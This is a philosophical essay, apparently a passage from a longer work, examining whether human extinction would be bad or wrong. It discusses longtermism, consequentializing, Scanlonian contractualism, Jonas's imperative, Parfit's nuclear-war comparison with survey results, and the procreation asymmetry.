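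The offset also depends on what humanity could have had later. In another of da Silva's cases, the salesman has only a weak batch, which would make everyone's life as good as the best life anyone now lives but leave humanity infertile. If people refuse the weak batch, he could bring the full-strength pill to a future generation. Da Silva thinks they should refuse, because the present generation has no special standing.

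He also appeals to the common intuition that the last human being's death is no worse than the death just before it, although it completes the extinction. This gives his view little support, because by the time one person is left, humanity has no future to lose. Someone who thinks that extinction is a further loss can therefore say that an earlier event caused that loss.

A further-loss theorist can accept the Highest High and still hold that extinction involves a further loss, because an outweighed loss is still a loss. Whether people should take the pill then depends on the bridge principle. Suppose the pill, option D, gives the present generation 120 units and nobody comes after them. D is 20 units better than A, so a maximiser must say that humanity would act wrongly by refusing the pill and surviving. Scheffler's prerogative would not permit refusal either, because taking the pill requires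 no sacrifice from the choosers. A satisficer with a threshold of 90 would permit both the pill and survival.

Da Silva says only that humanity "would not err" in taking a strong enough pill. He adds that people who still think extinction is necessarily bad may need to look beyond theories based on well-being, perhaps to an ethics of rules.

### Does a vast loss create a duty?

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend longtermism, roughly the view that influencing the far future for the better is one of the most important moral tasks today. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), their working paper that is now a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), is unusually careful to separate the evaluative question from the deontic one.

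Their axiological thesis is that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good then than in the near future. Their deontic thesis is that people ought to choose options of this kind in those decisions. "Best" means best in expectation, given what the agent ought to believe, and "ought" is relative to the same beliefs. They point out that the deontic thesis follows from the axiological one only if we assume consequentialism, which they do not want to do.

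They connect the two with what they call a stakes-sensitivity argument:

1. If a great deal is at stake, no serious constraint stands in the way, and the agent's prerogatives are fairly minor, the agent ought to choose a near-best option.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.
3. So in those decisions people ought to choose a near-best option.

If the axiological thesis is true, people ought to choose options that are near-best for the far future. "Near-best" might mean achieving at least 90% of the available good, so the first premise works like a satisficing principle that applies only under certain conditions. The premise is modest because it allows that some acts, such as torture, may be forbidden however much is at stake. Greaves and MacAskill support it by citing the common objection to Kant's view that one may not lie even to save a friend's life.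 They also observe that in wartime people may lose their usual freedom to enjoy luxuries or live with their families.

The space agency meets all the conditions. If everyone will die unless it launches, and it can deflect the asteroid for the price of a rocket without wronging anybody, it ought to launch. Non-consequentialists can agree. The argument is much less useful against voluntary childlessness. To prevent C, some people would have to bear and raise children they do not want, and freedom from that demand is not a minor prerogative. Greaves and MacAskill mainly discuss how people spend money and choose careers. They call it possible, but "far from obvious", that far-future effects also matter most in deciding whether to have a child.

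#### Small chances for many people

The premise is most controversial when the stakes are high only because tiny benefits to a huge number of people add up. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion spent carefully has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe caused by AI. A gift of $10,000 would have a proportionally smaller chance, one in ten billion. If 100 trillion people could live in the future, that chance is worth 10,000 lives in expectation. The same gift might instead save a child from dying of malaria.

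Somebody who rejects adding up benefits will compare people's claims one at a time, rather than comparing 10,000 expected lives with one. The child has a strong claim because the gift will save their life. Even if people who may never be born can have claims, each future person's claim rests on a one-in-ten-billion chance. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that future people's claims to assistance are extremely weak whether we judge them by prospects beforehand or by what eventually happens. She can hold this view without denying that the gift to prevent a catastrophe does more expected good.

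Greaves and MacAskill reply that this would prove too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any particular person. The same is true of somebody deciding whether to vote or to cut their carbon emissions. Yet at least some of these people have a duty to act, and the best explanation seems to be that so much is at stake overall. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that tiny chances never add up to a duty. But Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge in a footnote that nobody in these examples has to give up the chance to save many identified people. One could hold that small chances add up to a duty only when nobody has a strong competing claim, such as a dying child's claim to be saved.

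Karri Heikkinen, in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, also traces the conflict to the premise about stakes. He advises longtermists to argue directly against views that restrict adding up benefits and harms across people, rather than try to accommodate them.

Some people doubt that chances as small as one in ten billion should matter at all, even when we are only ranking options. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their case might fail. If this doubt is justified, it undermines the axiological thesis too, and a bridge principle cannot fix that problem.

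#### People whose existence depends on the choice

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen asks whether the axiological thesis could be true and the deontic one false. His doubt comes from the non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when people have children, and so, within a few generations, who exists. If a wasteful policy leaves people in 2300 with hard but worthwhile lives, and a thrifty policy would have led to different and happier people, the wasteful policy has harmed none of the people who exist. It may have made the future much worse, but the usual explanation of why that would be wrong does not apply, because nobody is worse off as a result.

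Greaves and MacAskill respond with the example of climate change. Most of the expected damage will affect people who are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. Governments clearly ought to act anyway. So either a duty can rest on impersonal differences in well-being, or we need some other account of this duty. Extinction is a harder case for them because the alternative to happy people is nobody at all. Someone might think we ought to ensure that any future people live well without thinking we ought to ensure that there are future people.

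#### Must people do the most good?

In her chapter "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best", Charlotte Unruh thinks that the duty to help others is limited from the start. She rejects the idea that people have a general duty to do good which prerogatives then limit. In her view, people must help others often enough, but they may choose whom and how, and they need not do what is best overall even when it would require little sacrifice.

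Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He imagines a man with his finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to rescue a drowning person. The man declines to press it, explaining that a rescue would do nothing for music, the cause he is committed to. Chappell finds it incredible that morality would allow this. He adds that if the button would prevent a genocide, it would be indecent for the man to press a second button that supports the arts instead.

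The lifeguard case is a convincing argument that we are not free to let people die when saving them requires no sacrifice. It gives weaker support for a duty to do the most good when that requires sacrifice, or when the beneficiaries are people who may never exist. Chappell also relies on a weaker reading of "ought". He says good people do more than their duties require, so we should ask what a morally ambitious person would choose, whether or not we call it a duty. On this reading, the stakes-sensitivity argument can show that preventing extinction is the best-supported choice, but not that someone who spends the money on a museum has acted wrongly.

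In a comment under the post, a reader describes a different gap and attributes the point to Mogensen. Perhaps benefits to different people add up fully when we rank outcomes but not when we weigh reasons for acting. Human extinction could then be astronomically bad, while our reason to prevent it would be only as strong as the claims of the people it would harm. Chappell finds this hard to accept because we might then have to do something while hoping to fail. He thinks we should want our best-justified act to happen, once our preferences cover the act itself as well as its results.

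### Can every duty be rewritten as a ranking?

If the act counts as part of the outcome, it may seem that we can derive any duty from a ranking of outcomes. Suppose that, under some moral theory, the laboratory director must keep a promise even though breaking it would make people happier. We can rank "she keeps her promise, and people are less happy" above "she breaks it, and people are happier". Under the maximising principle, she must then keep the promise. Philosophers call this consequentializing a theory. James Dreier suggested that it could be done for every plausible moral theory, and Douglas Portmore has defended a version of the project.

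Constraints make this difficult. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each have a duty not to commit murder, even to stop the other two from committing one murder each. Suppose, too, that outcomes differ only in who commits murder. If a single ranking and the maximising principle produced these duties, we could reason as follows:

1. If Ana is going to commit murder anyway, Ben must not add a murder of his own. So "only Ana murders" ranks above "Ana and Ben murder".
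2. Carl must not commit murder to stop Ana and Ben. So "Ana and Ben murder" ranks above "only Carl murders".
3. So "only Ana murders" ranks above "only Carl murders".
4. If we exchange Ana and Carl in steps 1 and 2, "only Carl murders" ranks above "only Ana murders".

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so a single ranking cannot work. Consequentializers therefore give each agent a separate ranking. Ana's ranking places one murder by Ana below two murders by other people, and Ben's does the same for a murder by Ben. The rankings may also have to change over time, since Ana must not commit murder today even to stop herself from committing two murders next week.

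These rankings can reproduce the constraint, but we can no longer use them to tell whether extinction would be bad. Suppose either Ana or Ben will release a pathogen that kills everyone. Ana's ranking may put "Ana kills everyone" below "Ben kills everyone", while Ben's reverses the order. Either way, the same people die and the same empty world follows. Someone who asks whether extinction would be bad expects an answer that doesn't depend on whose ranking we consult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which being simply good is being good from the point of view of the universe, rather than that of some person. Ana's and Ben's rankings are each from a person's point of view.

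Ana's ranking could show what is fitting for her to prefer, since she may well have special reason to hope that she is not the killer. But this preference, like the grandmother's special dread for her grandchildren, reflects her own place in the world rather than how bad the extinction is.

The derivation is also circular. The consequentializer ranked murder by Ana low for Ana because the theory already forbade her to commit it. If she then asked why she must not release the pathogen, telling her that the outcome ranks low for her would not help. The ranking might still be useful for comparing theories, or for working out what to do when an act only risks breaking a constraint, but it gives no independent evidence about how bad extinction is.

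Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that some theories cannot be recast as consequentialist at all. He started from the idea that consequentialists tell everyone to maximise the same good, and drew three conditions from it. One is that a theory must use the same ranking for all agents, which rules out the constraint on Ana, Ben and Carl. Another is that an agent must always have a permissible option. Suppose the agency can deflect only one of two asteroids, and a theory implies that it does wrong whichever it chooses. No ranking can reproduce that verdict, because at least one of a finite number of options is always unsurpassed, and the maximising principle permits it.

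Brown called his remaining condition dominance. Roughly, it requires the verdicts on different choices to fit together as if they came from one ranking. Scheffler's prerogative can violate this condition. When the generation could choose only between A and C, both were permissible, so a maximiser's ranking would have to rank A and C equally. When B was also available, A was permissible and C was not, so the same ranking would have to put A above C, which contradicts ranking them equally.

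Defenders of consequentializing can reply that "C when B was available" and "C when it was not" are different outcomes, and rank them separately. This saves the method, but the ranking then depends less on the world that results. In both cases the same people live the same lives, have no children, and die, so one extinction would rank below the other only because B was available in one case and nobody chose it.

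## Judging wrongness without ranking outcomes

Contractualists, unlike consequentializers, judge conduct without ranking outcomes. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. Whether a rejection is reasonable depends on how strong each person's reasons are for rejecting the principle, given other people's reasons for wanting it. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets choosing the name "contractualism", which suggests a bargain. On his theory, an act's rightness doesn't depend on any agreement, actual or imagined.

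### How the test works

Suikkanen's *Contractualism* starts from a cruder idea than Scanlon's, on which an act is right if the people it affects actually accept our reasons for it. But some people are so modest that they accept being treated badly. If the villagers downwind of the leaking laboratory think their lives hardly matter, they may not complain even when the director knows that the leak will kill people, and on the cruder idea the director would do them no wrong. Scanlon therefore asks what people could reasonably reject, whether or not they do reject it.

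1. Propose some principles. One permits laboratories to work with lethal pathogens behind leaking seals if repairs would delay the research, and another forbids it.
2. Imagine that people generally adopted each principle, and ask what lives they would lead. Under the permitting principle, some would die of infections. Under the forbidding one, scientists would wait a few months for results.
3. List the objections that individuals could raise on their own behalf. A villager can object to the permitting principle because it would cost her her life. The director can object to the forbidding one because it would hold up her work.
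4. Compare the strongest objection to each principle. Losing her life is a far heavier burden for the villager than the delay is for the director.
5. The villager can therefore reasonably reject the permitting principle, while nobody can reasonably reject the forbidding one. It is wrong for the director to carry on.

Not every objection is allowed at the third step. The villager may not object that the director would be wronging her, because the test is supposed to explain what is wrong and would otherwise be circular. She may not add her neighbours' burdens to her own. She also may not object that the world would be worse, because Scanlon excludes impersonal values, which are not tied to anybody's well-being, claims or status. But she can object to more than a loss of well-being, because people also have reason to want other things, such as control over their own bodies and being able to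 rely on what others tell them.

Scanlon calls this kind of justification interactive, since each person has to weigh their own reasons against everyone else's. He contrasts it with Gerald Gaus's theory, on which a moral principle is justified only if every citizen, judging by their own standards, prefers it to having no principle. On Gaus's theory, a billionaire with a private bunker who cared nothing for strangers could block a duty to pay for the rocket that would save them. He could not block it on Scanlon's theory, because the strangers' reason to want to live is much stronger than his reason to keep the money.

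### Comparing people one at a time

Someone who adds up burdens will favour the principle with the smallest total, while Scanlon favours the one whose strongest individual objection is weakest. The two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose repairing a laboratory's seals would impose a burden of 1 unit on each of a billion people, perhaps through a slightly more expensive medicine, while leaving the seals alone would kill one technician, a burden of a million units. The total burden is a billion units with the repair and a million without it, so adding up favours leaving the seals alone. Scanlon's test compares the technician's million units with each customer's 1, so it requires the repair.

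Small burdens can still add up within one life. If people did something trivially harmful to the technician every day, she could object to the combined harm. Numbers can also matter, according to Suikkanen. When the strongest objections to two principles are equally serious, we should prefer the principle to which fewer people have such an objection. This breaks ties without requiring a total of good or bad.

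So the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone, which Derek Parfit thought very important, has no special significance under the test. The villager's objection to dying early and in pain is equally strong whether the pathogen kills her village, most of humanity or everyone, and in each case it is enough to make releasing the pathogen wrong.

Two policies can also impose the same burdens on the same number of people but differ in whether someone could reject them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* compares a principle that distributes burdens by race with one that distributes them at random. If a shelter has room for a tenth of the population, a lottery and a racial quota may leave equally many people outside. The people excluded by the quota can object to the disrespect as well as the danger. A ranking that counted only deaths and lost years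 would treat the two policies as equal.

Contractualists do need some evaluative concepts. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) says that his theory rests on claims about what individuals have reason to want, which are in various senses claims about what is good for them. The test depends on dying being bad for the villager, not on how bad her death makes the world or whether an empty world would be worse than a populated one.

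### Which reasons count against extinction

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applies contractualism to four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, mean the loss of rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause various psychological traumas. She concludes that contractualists may count only the last two.

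Finneron-Burns argues that to wrong people is to fail to take their interests into account, so we can wrong only those who did, do or will exist. If a couple follow a principle that allows them not to have a child, the child they would have had never exists, and so never bears a burden as a result. Following Rivka Weinberg, she adds that existence is a precondition for having interests, not an interest itself.

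Scanlon's contractualism excludes impersonal values, so the loss of rational life and civilisation does not count as a reason why extinction would be wrong. Once everyone has gone, nobody is left to miss mathematics or music. A composer alive today might well despair if she learned that nobody would ever hear her work, but her despair is a burden on her, which a contractualist can count as psychological trauma.

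Such traumas could be severe. Finneron-Burns cites P. D. James's *The Children of Men*, a novel about a world in which people can no longer have children, and Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife*, in which he argues that much of what we do would lose its point for us if we knew humanity was about to end. Dread of Being Extinct can therefore help make extinction wrong, but only because living people feel it. Suikkanen notes that distress at other people's suffering can also ground an objection, though usually a weaker one than the sufferers have.

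If only these two reasons count, the verdict depends heavily on how humanity dies out.

| Way of dying out | Burdens on people who exist | Does anyone act wrongly? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deliberately releases a lethal pathogen | Pain, fear and early death | Yes |
| Someone kills everyone in their sleep without warning | Early death | Yes |
| Someone secretly sterilises everyone | Loss of control over their bodies, childlessness against their will, despair | Yes |
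| An asteroid hits that nobody could have foreseen | Pain, fear and early death | No, since nobody had a choice |
| Everyone freely decides to have no children | Perhaps none, if nobody regrets it and the last people have care | No |

If Scanlon is right that intentions don't directly affect whether an act is permissible, the motive makes no difference to the first three verdicts. Poisoning everyone to spare the animals, as a pro-extinctionist might, would be as impermissible as doing it out of spite.

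Finneron-Burns's position resembles an equivalence view, but it is about wrongness rather than badness, so she can hold it without denying that the empty world would be bad.

The table simplifies voluntary extinction, because people can unanimously agree to something they could reasonably reject. People who renounced children because their rulers had taught them to despise themselves would, like the modest villagers, have a strong objection to their treatment even if they never raised it. Their choice matters morally only if they make it freely and have a decent alternative.

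The youngest members of the last generation might also have an objection. They would grow old with nobody to farm, nurse or repair the pipes, and some of them would have been infants when everyone else decided. Adults who do not want children could object that a duty to have them would be a very heavy burden. Scanlon allows that facts about the strength of reasons may not be fully determinate, so there might be no right answer about which objection is stronger. A third principle permits everyone to remain childless provided that they first store food and arrange care for those who will die last. If such arrangements are possible, the young have much less to object to, and nobody has to become a parent.

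### Do people who might have existed have a claim?

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that contractualists don't have to ignore people who will never be born. They broadly agree with Finneron-Burns about pain and death, and with much of what Johann Frick says about the value of humanity as a whole. But they object to Finneron-Burns's assumption that merely possible people can have no claim to exist.

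They first consider two other replies to Finneron-Burns. Rahul Kumar points out that we can wrong people without burdening them, as a careless driver wrongs someone he misses only by luck. Perhaps we can also wrong someone who is not burdened because she never exists. Finneron-Burns has answered that the driver neglects the interests attached to a position that an actual person could occupy, and that existence is not one of those interests.

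Other philosophers give non-existence a value of zero for the person who is never created. On their view, a happy life would be better for her than non-existence, so we would burden her by not creating her. Beard and Kaczmarek reject this reply because it would leave contractualists able to permit almost nothing. Nearly every principle affects who will be born, so nearly every principle would face a powerful objection from some possible person.

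Beard and Kaczmarek's answer relies on a posthumous paper by Parfit, who thought that coming into existence can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. Finneron-Burns considers the world where a couple have no child and finds nobody there who bears a burden. Beard and Kaczmarek consider instead the world where the couple do have a child, who is glad to be alive. In their view, her interest in that life gives her a reason to reject the principle that would prevent it. If the couple remain childless, they fail to do something that would have been good for her, and we could call this a wrong even though it leaves her no worse off.

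Beard and Kaczmarek also consider a child whose life would be full of misery. They suspect Finneron-Burns would say that parents wrong such a child by creating it. If so, a burden can count even though it comes with existence, and they see no reason why a benefit that comes with existence should not count too.

Contractualists can reply that if the parents create the miserable child, there will be somebody to whom they cannot justify what they have done, whereas if they do not create the happy child, there will be no such person. Neither verdict depends on a complaint from someone who never exists. This reply would give contractualists a reason to accept the procreation asymmetry, the claim that we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason, or no duty, to create happy ones.

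Scanlon's explanation of why we should care about morality supports the same reply. He thinks we should accept standards that we can justify to everyone because this is a good way of living together with others. Nobody lives together, even across centuries, with a person who never exists. Beard and Kaczmarek could answer that this begs the question, because the couple are deciding whether the child will be one of those others. The couple can avoid this objection by asking, for each option, whether there would be anyone they could not justify their choice to if they took it. If they remained childless, there would be no such person.

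Even if possible people do have claims, almost every couple would have to have as many children as they could if a whole happy life counted for as much as a similar benefit to an existing person. Beard and Kaczmarek avoid this by giving claims to be better off some priority over claims to exist. Let *c* be the strength of a possible child's claim after this discount, and *b* the burden on a couple who do not want a child.

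The couple act wrongly by remaining childless if *c* is greater than *b*, even in a crowded world where humanity is in no danger, and do no wrong if *c* is smaller, even if humanity will end with them. The millions of descendants they might have had make no difference, because contractualists do not add claims together, and no distant descendant has a stronger claim than the child. Because Sidgwick added up the lost happiness, he could excuse one person's celibacy while calling universal celibacy a crime. Contractualists cannot reach both verdicts just by accepting that a possible child has a claim to exist. They would also have to show that the approach of extinction changes *b* or *c*, or find someone else with a complaint.

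Parfit suggested another way to widen the theory, which was to let existing people reject principles for impartial reasons, including reasons to care about the well-being of whoever will live. Existing people could then object to extinction because of the happy lives it would prevent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this kind of contractualism may converge with rule consequentialism, the theory that we should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Deciding whether extinction would be wrong would then require judging outcomes, which Scanlon's version was meant to avoid.

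Beard and Kaczmarek concede that their arguments could not force a contractualist to accept claims to exist, and they regard denying such claims as one legitimate position among several. Suikkanen's book supports this conclusion. He argues that every plausible ethical view has a contractualist version that gives the same verdicts, just as consequentializers claim that each has a consequentialist version. If he is right, accepting contractualism does not settle whether the unborn have claims, and one has to argue directly about which objections should count.

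### Debts to earlier generations

Finneron-Burns's own account of whom we can wrong includes people who lived in the past. In a companion paper, *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong our forebears, because some of them gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less morally worthwhile.

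Suppose a woman died in 1944 carrying messages for the resistance so that later generations could live in freedom. Nobody can now make her life longer or less painful, but how worthwhile her sacrifice was may depend partly on what later people do. If her grandchildren's generation gave up what she died for without a good reason, she might have a complaint against them. This argument assumes that we can wrong the dead. Some philosophers deny this, but many people accept something like it when they keep promises they made to dying relatives.

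This gives contractualists a complaint against voluntary extinction that does not come from the unborn, but it may not be very strong. Three generations have already enjoyed the freedom she fought for, and extinction would not undo that. She also acted without asking her successors, and we do not usually think an unrequested gift creates heavy obligations. If a man plants an orchard for his great-grandchildren, his granddaughter should perhaps not destroy it for fun, but she need not have children so that someone can eat the apples. If we compare claims one at a time, her interest in deciding whether to become a mother seems much stronger than his interest in having the fruit eaten.

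The argument also depends on what the sacrifice was for. If the messenger died so that whoever lived later would be free, a last generation that lived in freedom and then died out would not have frustrated her aim. That generation would have frustrated her aim if she died so that there would always be people, but then we have to ask whether that aim was worth having. Scanlon holds that achieving an aim makes someone's life better only if there is reason to pursue it. His example of a foolish aim is getting up at exactly the same time every day, and no one would be obliged to keep up that habit for someone who had died.

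So Kaczmarek and Beard's argument does rely on an evaluative judgement, that humanity's survival was a reasonable thing to make sacrifices for. This is weaker than the claim that extinction would be bad. Someone could accept it in the way one accepts that restoring an old steam engine is worthwhile, without thinking the world is worse if nobody does. But a pro-extinctionist who thinks that survival does more harm than good will reject even the weaker judgement. She will say that the messenger gave her life for a mistake, and that admiring the messenger's courage honours her better than repeating the mistake.

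### Jonas's imperative

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, proposed a duty not to end humanity that does not depend on anyone, living or dead, having a complaint. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979 in German, 1984 in English), he argued that modern technology had given people powers that earlier ethics never had to address. Under his new imperative, we must act so that the effects of our actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. Its negative form is that we must not destroy the future possibility of such life.

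Jonas contrasted this with Kant's requirement that we act only on principles we could consistently will everyone to follow. He saw no contradiction in willing that humanity should end, or that the present generation should secure its happiness in a way that prevents later ones from existing. In his view, a person may risk her own life, but no generation may choose non-existence for humanity. He admitted that this is hard to justify, and perhaps impossible without religion.

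Jonas's imperative would make a peaceful extinction wrong even if nobody regretted it, whereas Finneron-Burns's reasons give no grounds for opposing one. Jonas held that we are responsible to the idea of humanity, which requires that there be human beings to embody it. He did not think that possible people have a right to be born.

Jonas was not asking people to produce as much happiness, or as many people, as possible. A couple who stay childless in a populated world leave human life possible. He directed his imperative mainly at public policy, so it applies more clearly to a government that builds a doomsday weapon than to a couple's decision whether to have children. This focus also makes the imperative hard to apply to universal childlessness, because if each couple decides separately and none could save humanity alone, it is unclear who, if anyone, has destroyed the possibility of human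 life.

Someone could accept the prohibition as basic, as many people accept the prohibition on killing, without taking a view on whether an empty world is worse. Jonas, however, argued that living things have purposes, that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and that it is therefore better for there to be something with purposes than nothing. He thought human beings matter especially because they can take responsibility. The duty he defends therefore rests openly on the claim that humanity's existence is good.

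Jonas argues from the claim that there ought to be human beings to the claim that we ought to see to it that there are. A claim about what ought to exist doesn't by itself give anyone a duty, so he needs a principle that connects the two. His principle is that we are responsible for whatever is valuable and in our power, as parents are responsible for a newborn baby. But a baby already exists and will suffer if its parents neglect it. If they had never conceived it, they would have neglected nobody. Likewise, the last generation would not neglect anyone by having no children.

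### What we owe to each other

Jonas tried to account for a duty that no individual could claim from us. Scanlon leaves room outside his theory for reasons that don't rest on an individual's claim. He recalls that he first presented contractualism as an account of morality in general, but by 1998 had come to see that it covers only the part of what people call morality that he named "what we owe to each other". He placed other faults outside that part, including failing to care about developing one's talents or about one's children.

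Parfit suspected that this made the theory trivial, since Scanlon might just be describing whatever part of morality happened to fit it. Scanlon replies that the boundary has an independent basis, because we have different reasons for caring about different kinds of fault. He thinks we can see this in the kind of remorse each calls for. Someone who has let a villager die has failed to treat her in a way that he could justify to her, while someone who has wasted a great gift for mathematics may have nobody to apologise to.

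Impersonal values also lie outside the theory. Scanlon thinks we may have reason not to flood the Grand Canyon or destroy the rainforests, even where no individual could reject a principle allowing it. Similarly, the end of music and the sciences might be a great loss and a reason to prevent extinction, even though Finneron-Burns could not count it as an objection.

Scanlon suggests that duties to animals might also fall outside what we owe to each other, or that trustees might raise objections on the animals' behalf. If contractualists admit trustees, a trustee for battery hens could object to principles that require humanity to continue, at least while people keep hens in cages.

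The limit affects what we can conclude if nobody could object to an extinction. Everson's *A Unified Moral Terrain?* separates two claims in Scanlon's theory. The first is that an act is right if and only if principles that nobody could reasonably reject permit it, and otherwise it is wrong. The second is that we ought to treat rational creatures only in ways that such principles would allow. If the first claim covers all of morality, a peaceful extinction that wrongs nobody is right, and no moral question about it remains. The second claim leaves open whether there are moral reasons that do not concern how we treat rational creatures.

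Suppose the last generation freely chooses to have no children, arranges care for its youngest members and owes the dead nothing that outweighs its own claims. One of its members might still think that the absence of future people is a terrible waste, and that this was a strong reason for some of them to have children. She could tell the others that they had made a bad choice, but not that they had wronged her or anyone else.

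## Whether the absence of future people is bad, wrong to bring about, or neither

A member of the last generation who calls the absence of future people a terrible waste is answering the evaluative question. Derek Parfit gave that question its best-known form at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought that the difference between the two wars is much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild.

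*Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) quotes a passage in which Parfit describes two groups who might agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret all the happiness that the war prevented. Others would regret the loss of the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community, which Sidgwick called the "ideal goods". Parfit's phrase "badness of this crime" mixes an evaluative word with a deontic one, although his comparison does not require anyone to have committed a crime.

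### Surveys of Parfit's comparison

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public to consider a version of the comparison. They replaced "peace", which has pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe", did not say what caused the catastrophe, and lowered 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and everyone's death last then said which difference was greater "in terms of badness". The researchers counted participants who chose the difference between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

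They randomly assigned participants to this plain version or one of four variants. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British sample (1,251 people) | US sample (855 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
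| Plain, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, goes on to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

All these increases over the plain version were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the US. Among 196 Oxford students, the figures were 37% for the plain version and 77% for the happy future. The researchers also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% chose the step to extinction even in the plain version. Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term unless prompted to think about it.

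Some of the 77% of British participants who gave the majority answer may still have seen a further loss in extinction. On Torres's straight line, the first 80% of deaths add 0.8*hN* of badness, and the remaining 20% add 0.2*hN* plus the further loss *L*, so the last step is greater only if *L* is more than 0.6*hN*. Someone could think that losing the whole future is half as bad as killing everyone alive, which is a large further loss, and still give the majority answer. In Parfit's original version, *L* would have to be more than 0.98*hN* for the last step to be greater. The experiments show that most people do not spontaneously think the further loss is enormous, but they do not show how many think there is one.

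The main question was about badness, and nobody in the scenarios caused the catastrophe or failed to stop it. In a separate study, 183 Americans rated their moral obligation to prevent extinction at an average of 5.7 on a seven-point scale. We can't tell from this rating whether they thought the obligation was stronger than the one to prevent a catastrophe that kills 80% of people. So the table doesn't show that most people see nothing special about the duty to prevent extinction.

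More recent surveys suggest that people don't keep the two questions apart. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% to 70% of participants in the US and China called extinction within the next century a bad outcome, while 7% to 9% called it good and the rest neither. The reasons for its badness that Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of human progress, the pain of those dying, and our failure to uphold a duty to protect future generations. The last reason appeals to a moral duty to explain why the outcome would be bad.

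Respondents' views about priorities were less clear. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the highest priority of governments and society. But when another sample ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, below law and order and above transport. People can evidently think an outcome would be terrible without putting its prevention first.

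### The procreation asymmetry as two claims

Parfit's classical utilitarians assume that the world is better if it contains more happy people. Many of us do not think this way in ordinary life. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of road safety. The people whom a safer road saves will have descendants, who together will enjoy far more well-being than the people saved. Yet nobody counts the descendants' happiness as a benefit of the road.

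This attitude is one half of the procreation asymmetry. In *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, Frick (2014) distinguishes an evaluative version of the asymmetry from a normative one, which is about reasons. According to the evaluative version, other things being equal, creating a person whose life is not worth living makes the world worse, but creating a person whose life is worth living does not make it better.

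As a claim about duty, the asymmetry is that, other things being equal, it is wrong to create a miserable person but not wrong to decline to create a happy one. Frick goes further in his normative version, denying that we have any moral reason to create a person just because their life would be happy. On a less demanding view, we have a weak reason to create happy people, but never a duty.

If humanity died out peacefully because its last generation had no children, someone who accepts only the claim about duty could say that generation did nothing wrong and still agree with Parfit that the loss was immense. The evaluative claim, however, rules out counting the happiness of people who were never born as part of that loss.

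### Why neutrality about value is unstable

Let A now be the outcome in which a couple have no child. In B they have a child whose lifetime well-being is 1, and in C the same child has a lifetime well-being of 2. Zero is the level below which a life is not worth living, and nothing else differs. If adding a happy person is neutral, and "neutral" means "equally good", we can reason as follows:

1. A is exactly as good as B.
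2. A is exactly as good as C.
3. So B is exactly as good as C.
4. But C is better than B, since the same people exist in both, the child is better off in C, and nobody is worse off.

Broome concludes that neutrality cannot be equality of value. A defender of neutrality can answer that A and B are incomparable, meaning that A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor exactly as good. Step 3 then no longer follows, because A can be incomparable with both B and C even though C is better than B. Similarly, someone might be unable to rank a poem against either of two paintings but still know which painting is better.

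This removes the contradiction, but it has surprising results when something else changes besides the number of people. Mogensen sets out Broome's argument with cases like these:

| Outcome | Well-being of a person who exists anyway | Well-being of a possible person |
|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | Never exists |
| E | 5 | 1 |
| F | 4 | 4 |
| G | 6 | 1 |
| H | 5 | 5 |

F has the same people as E, but their total well-being is higher and equally shared, so F is better than E. E differs from D only by a neutral addition, so E is not worse than D. Therefore F is not worse than D. But compared with D, F makes the person who exists anyway worse off by 1, which is bad, and adds a person, which is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out bad things.

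A neutral addition can also cancel out a good change. H is better than G for the same reasons that F is better than E. H differs from D only by a neutral addition, so H is not better than D. Therefore G is not better than D either, even though the person who exists anyway gains 1 in G and the only other change is neutral.

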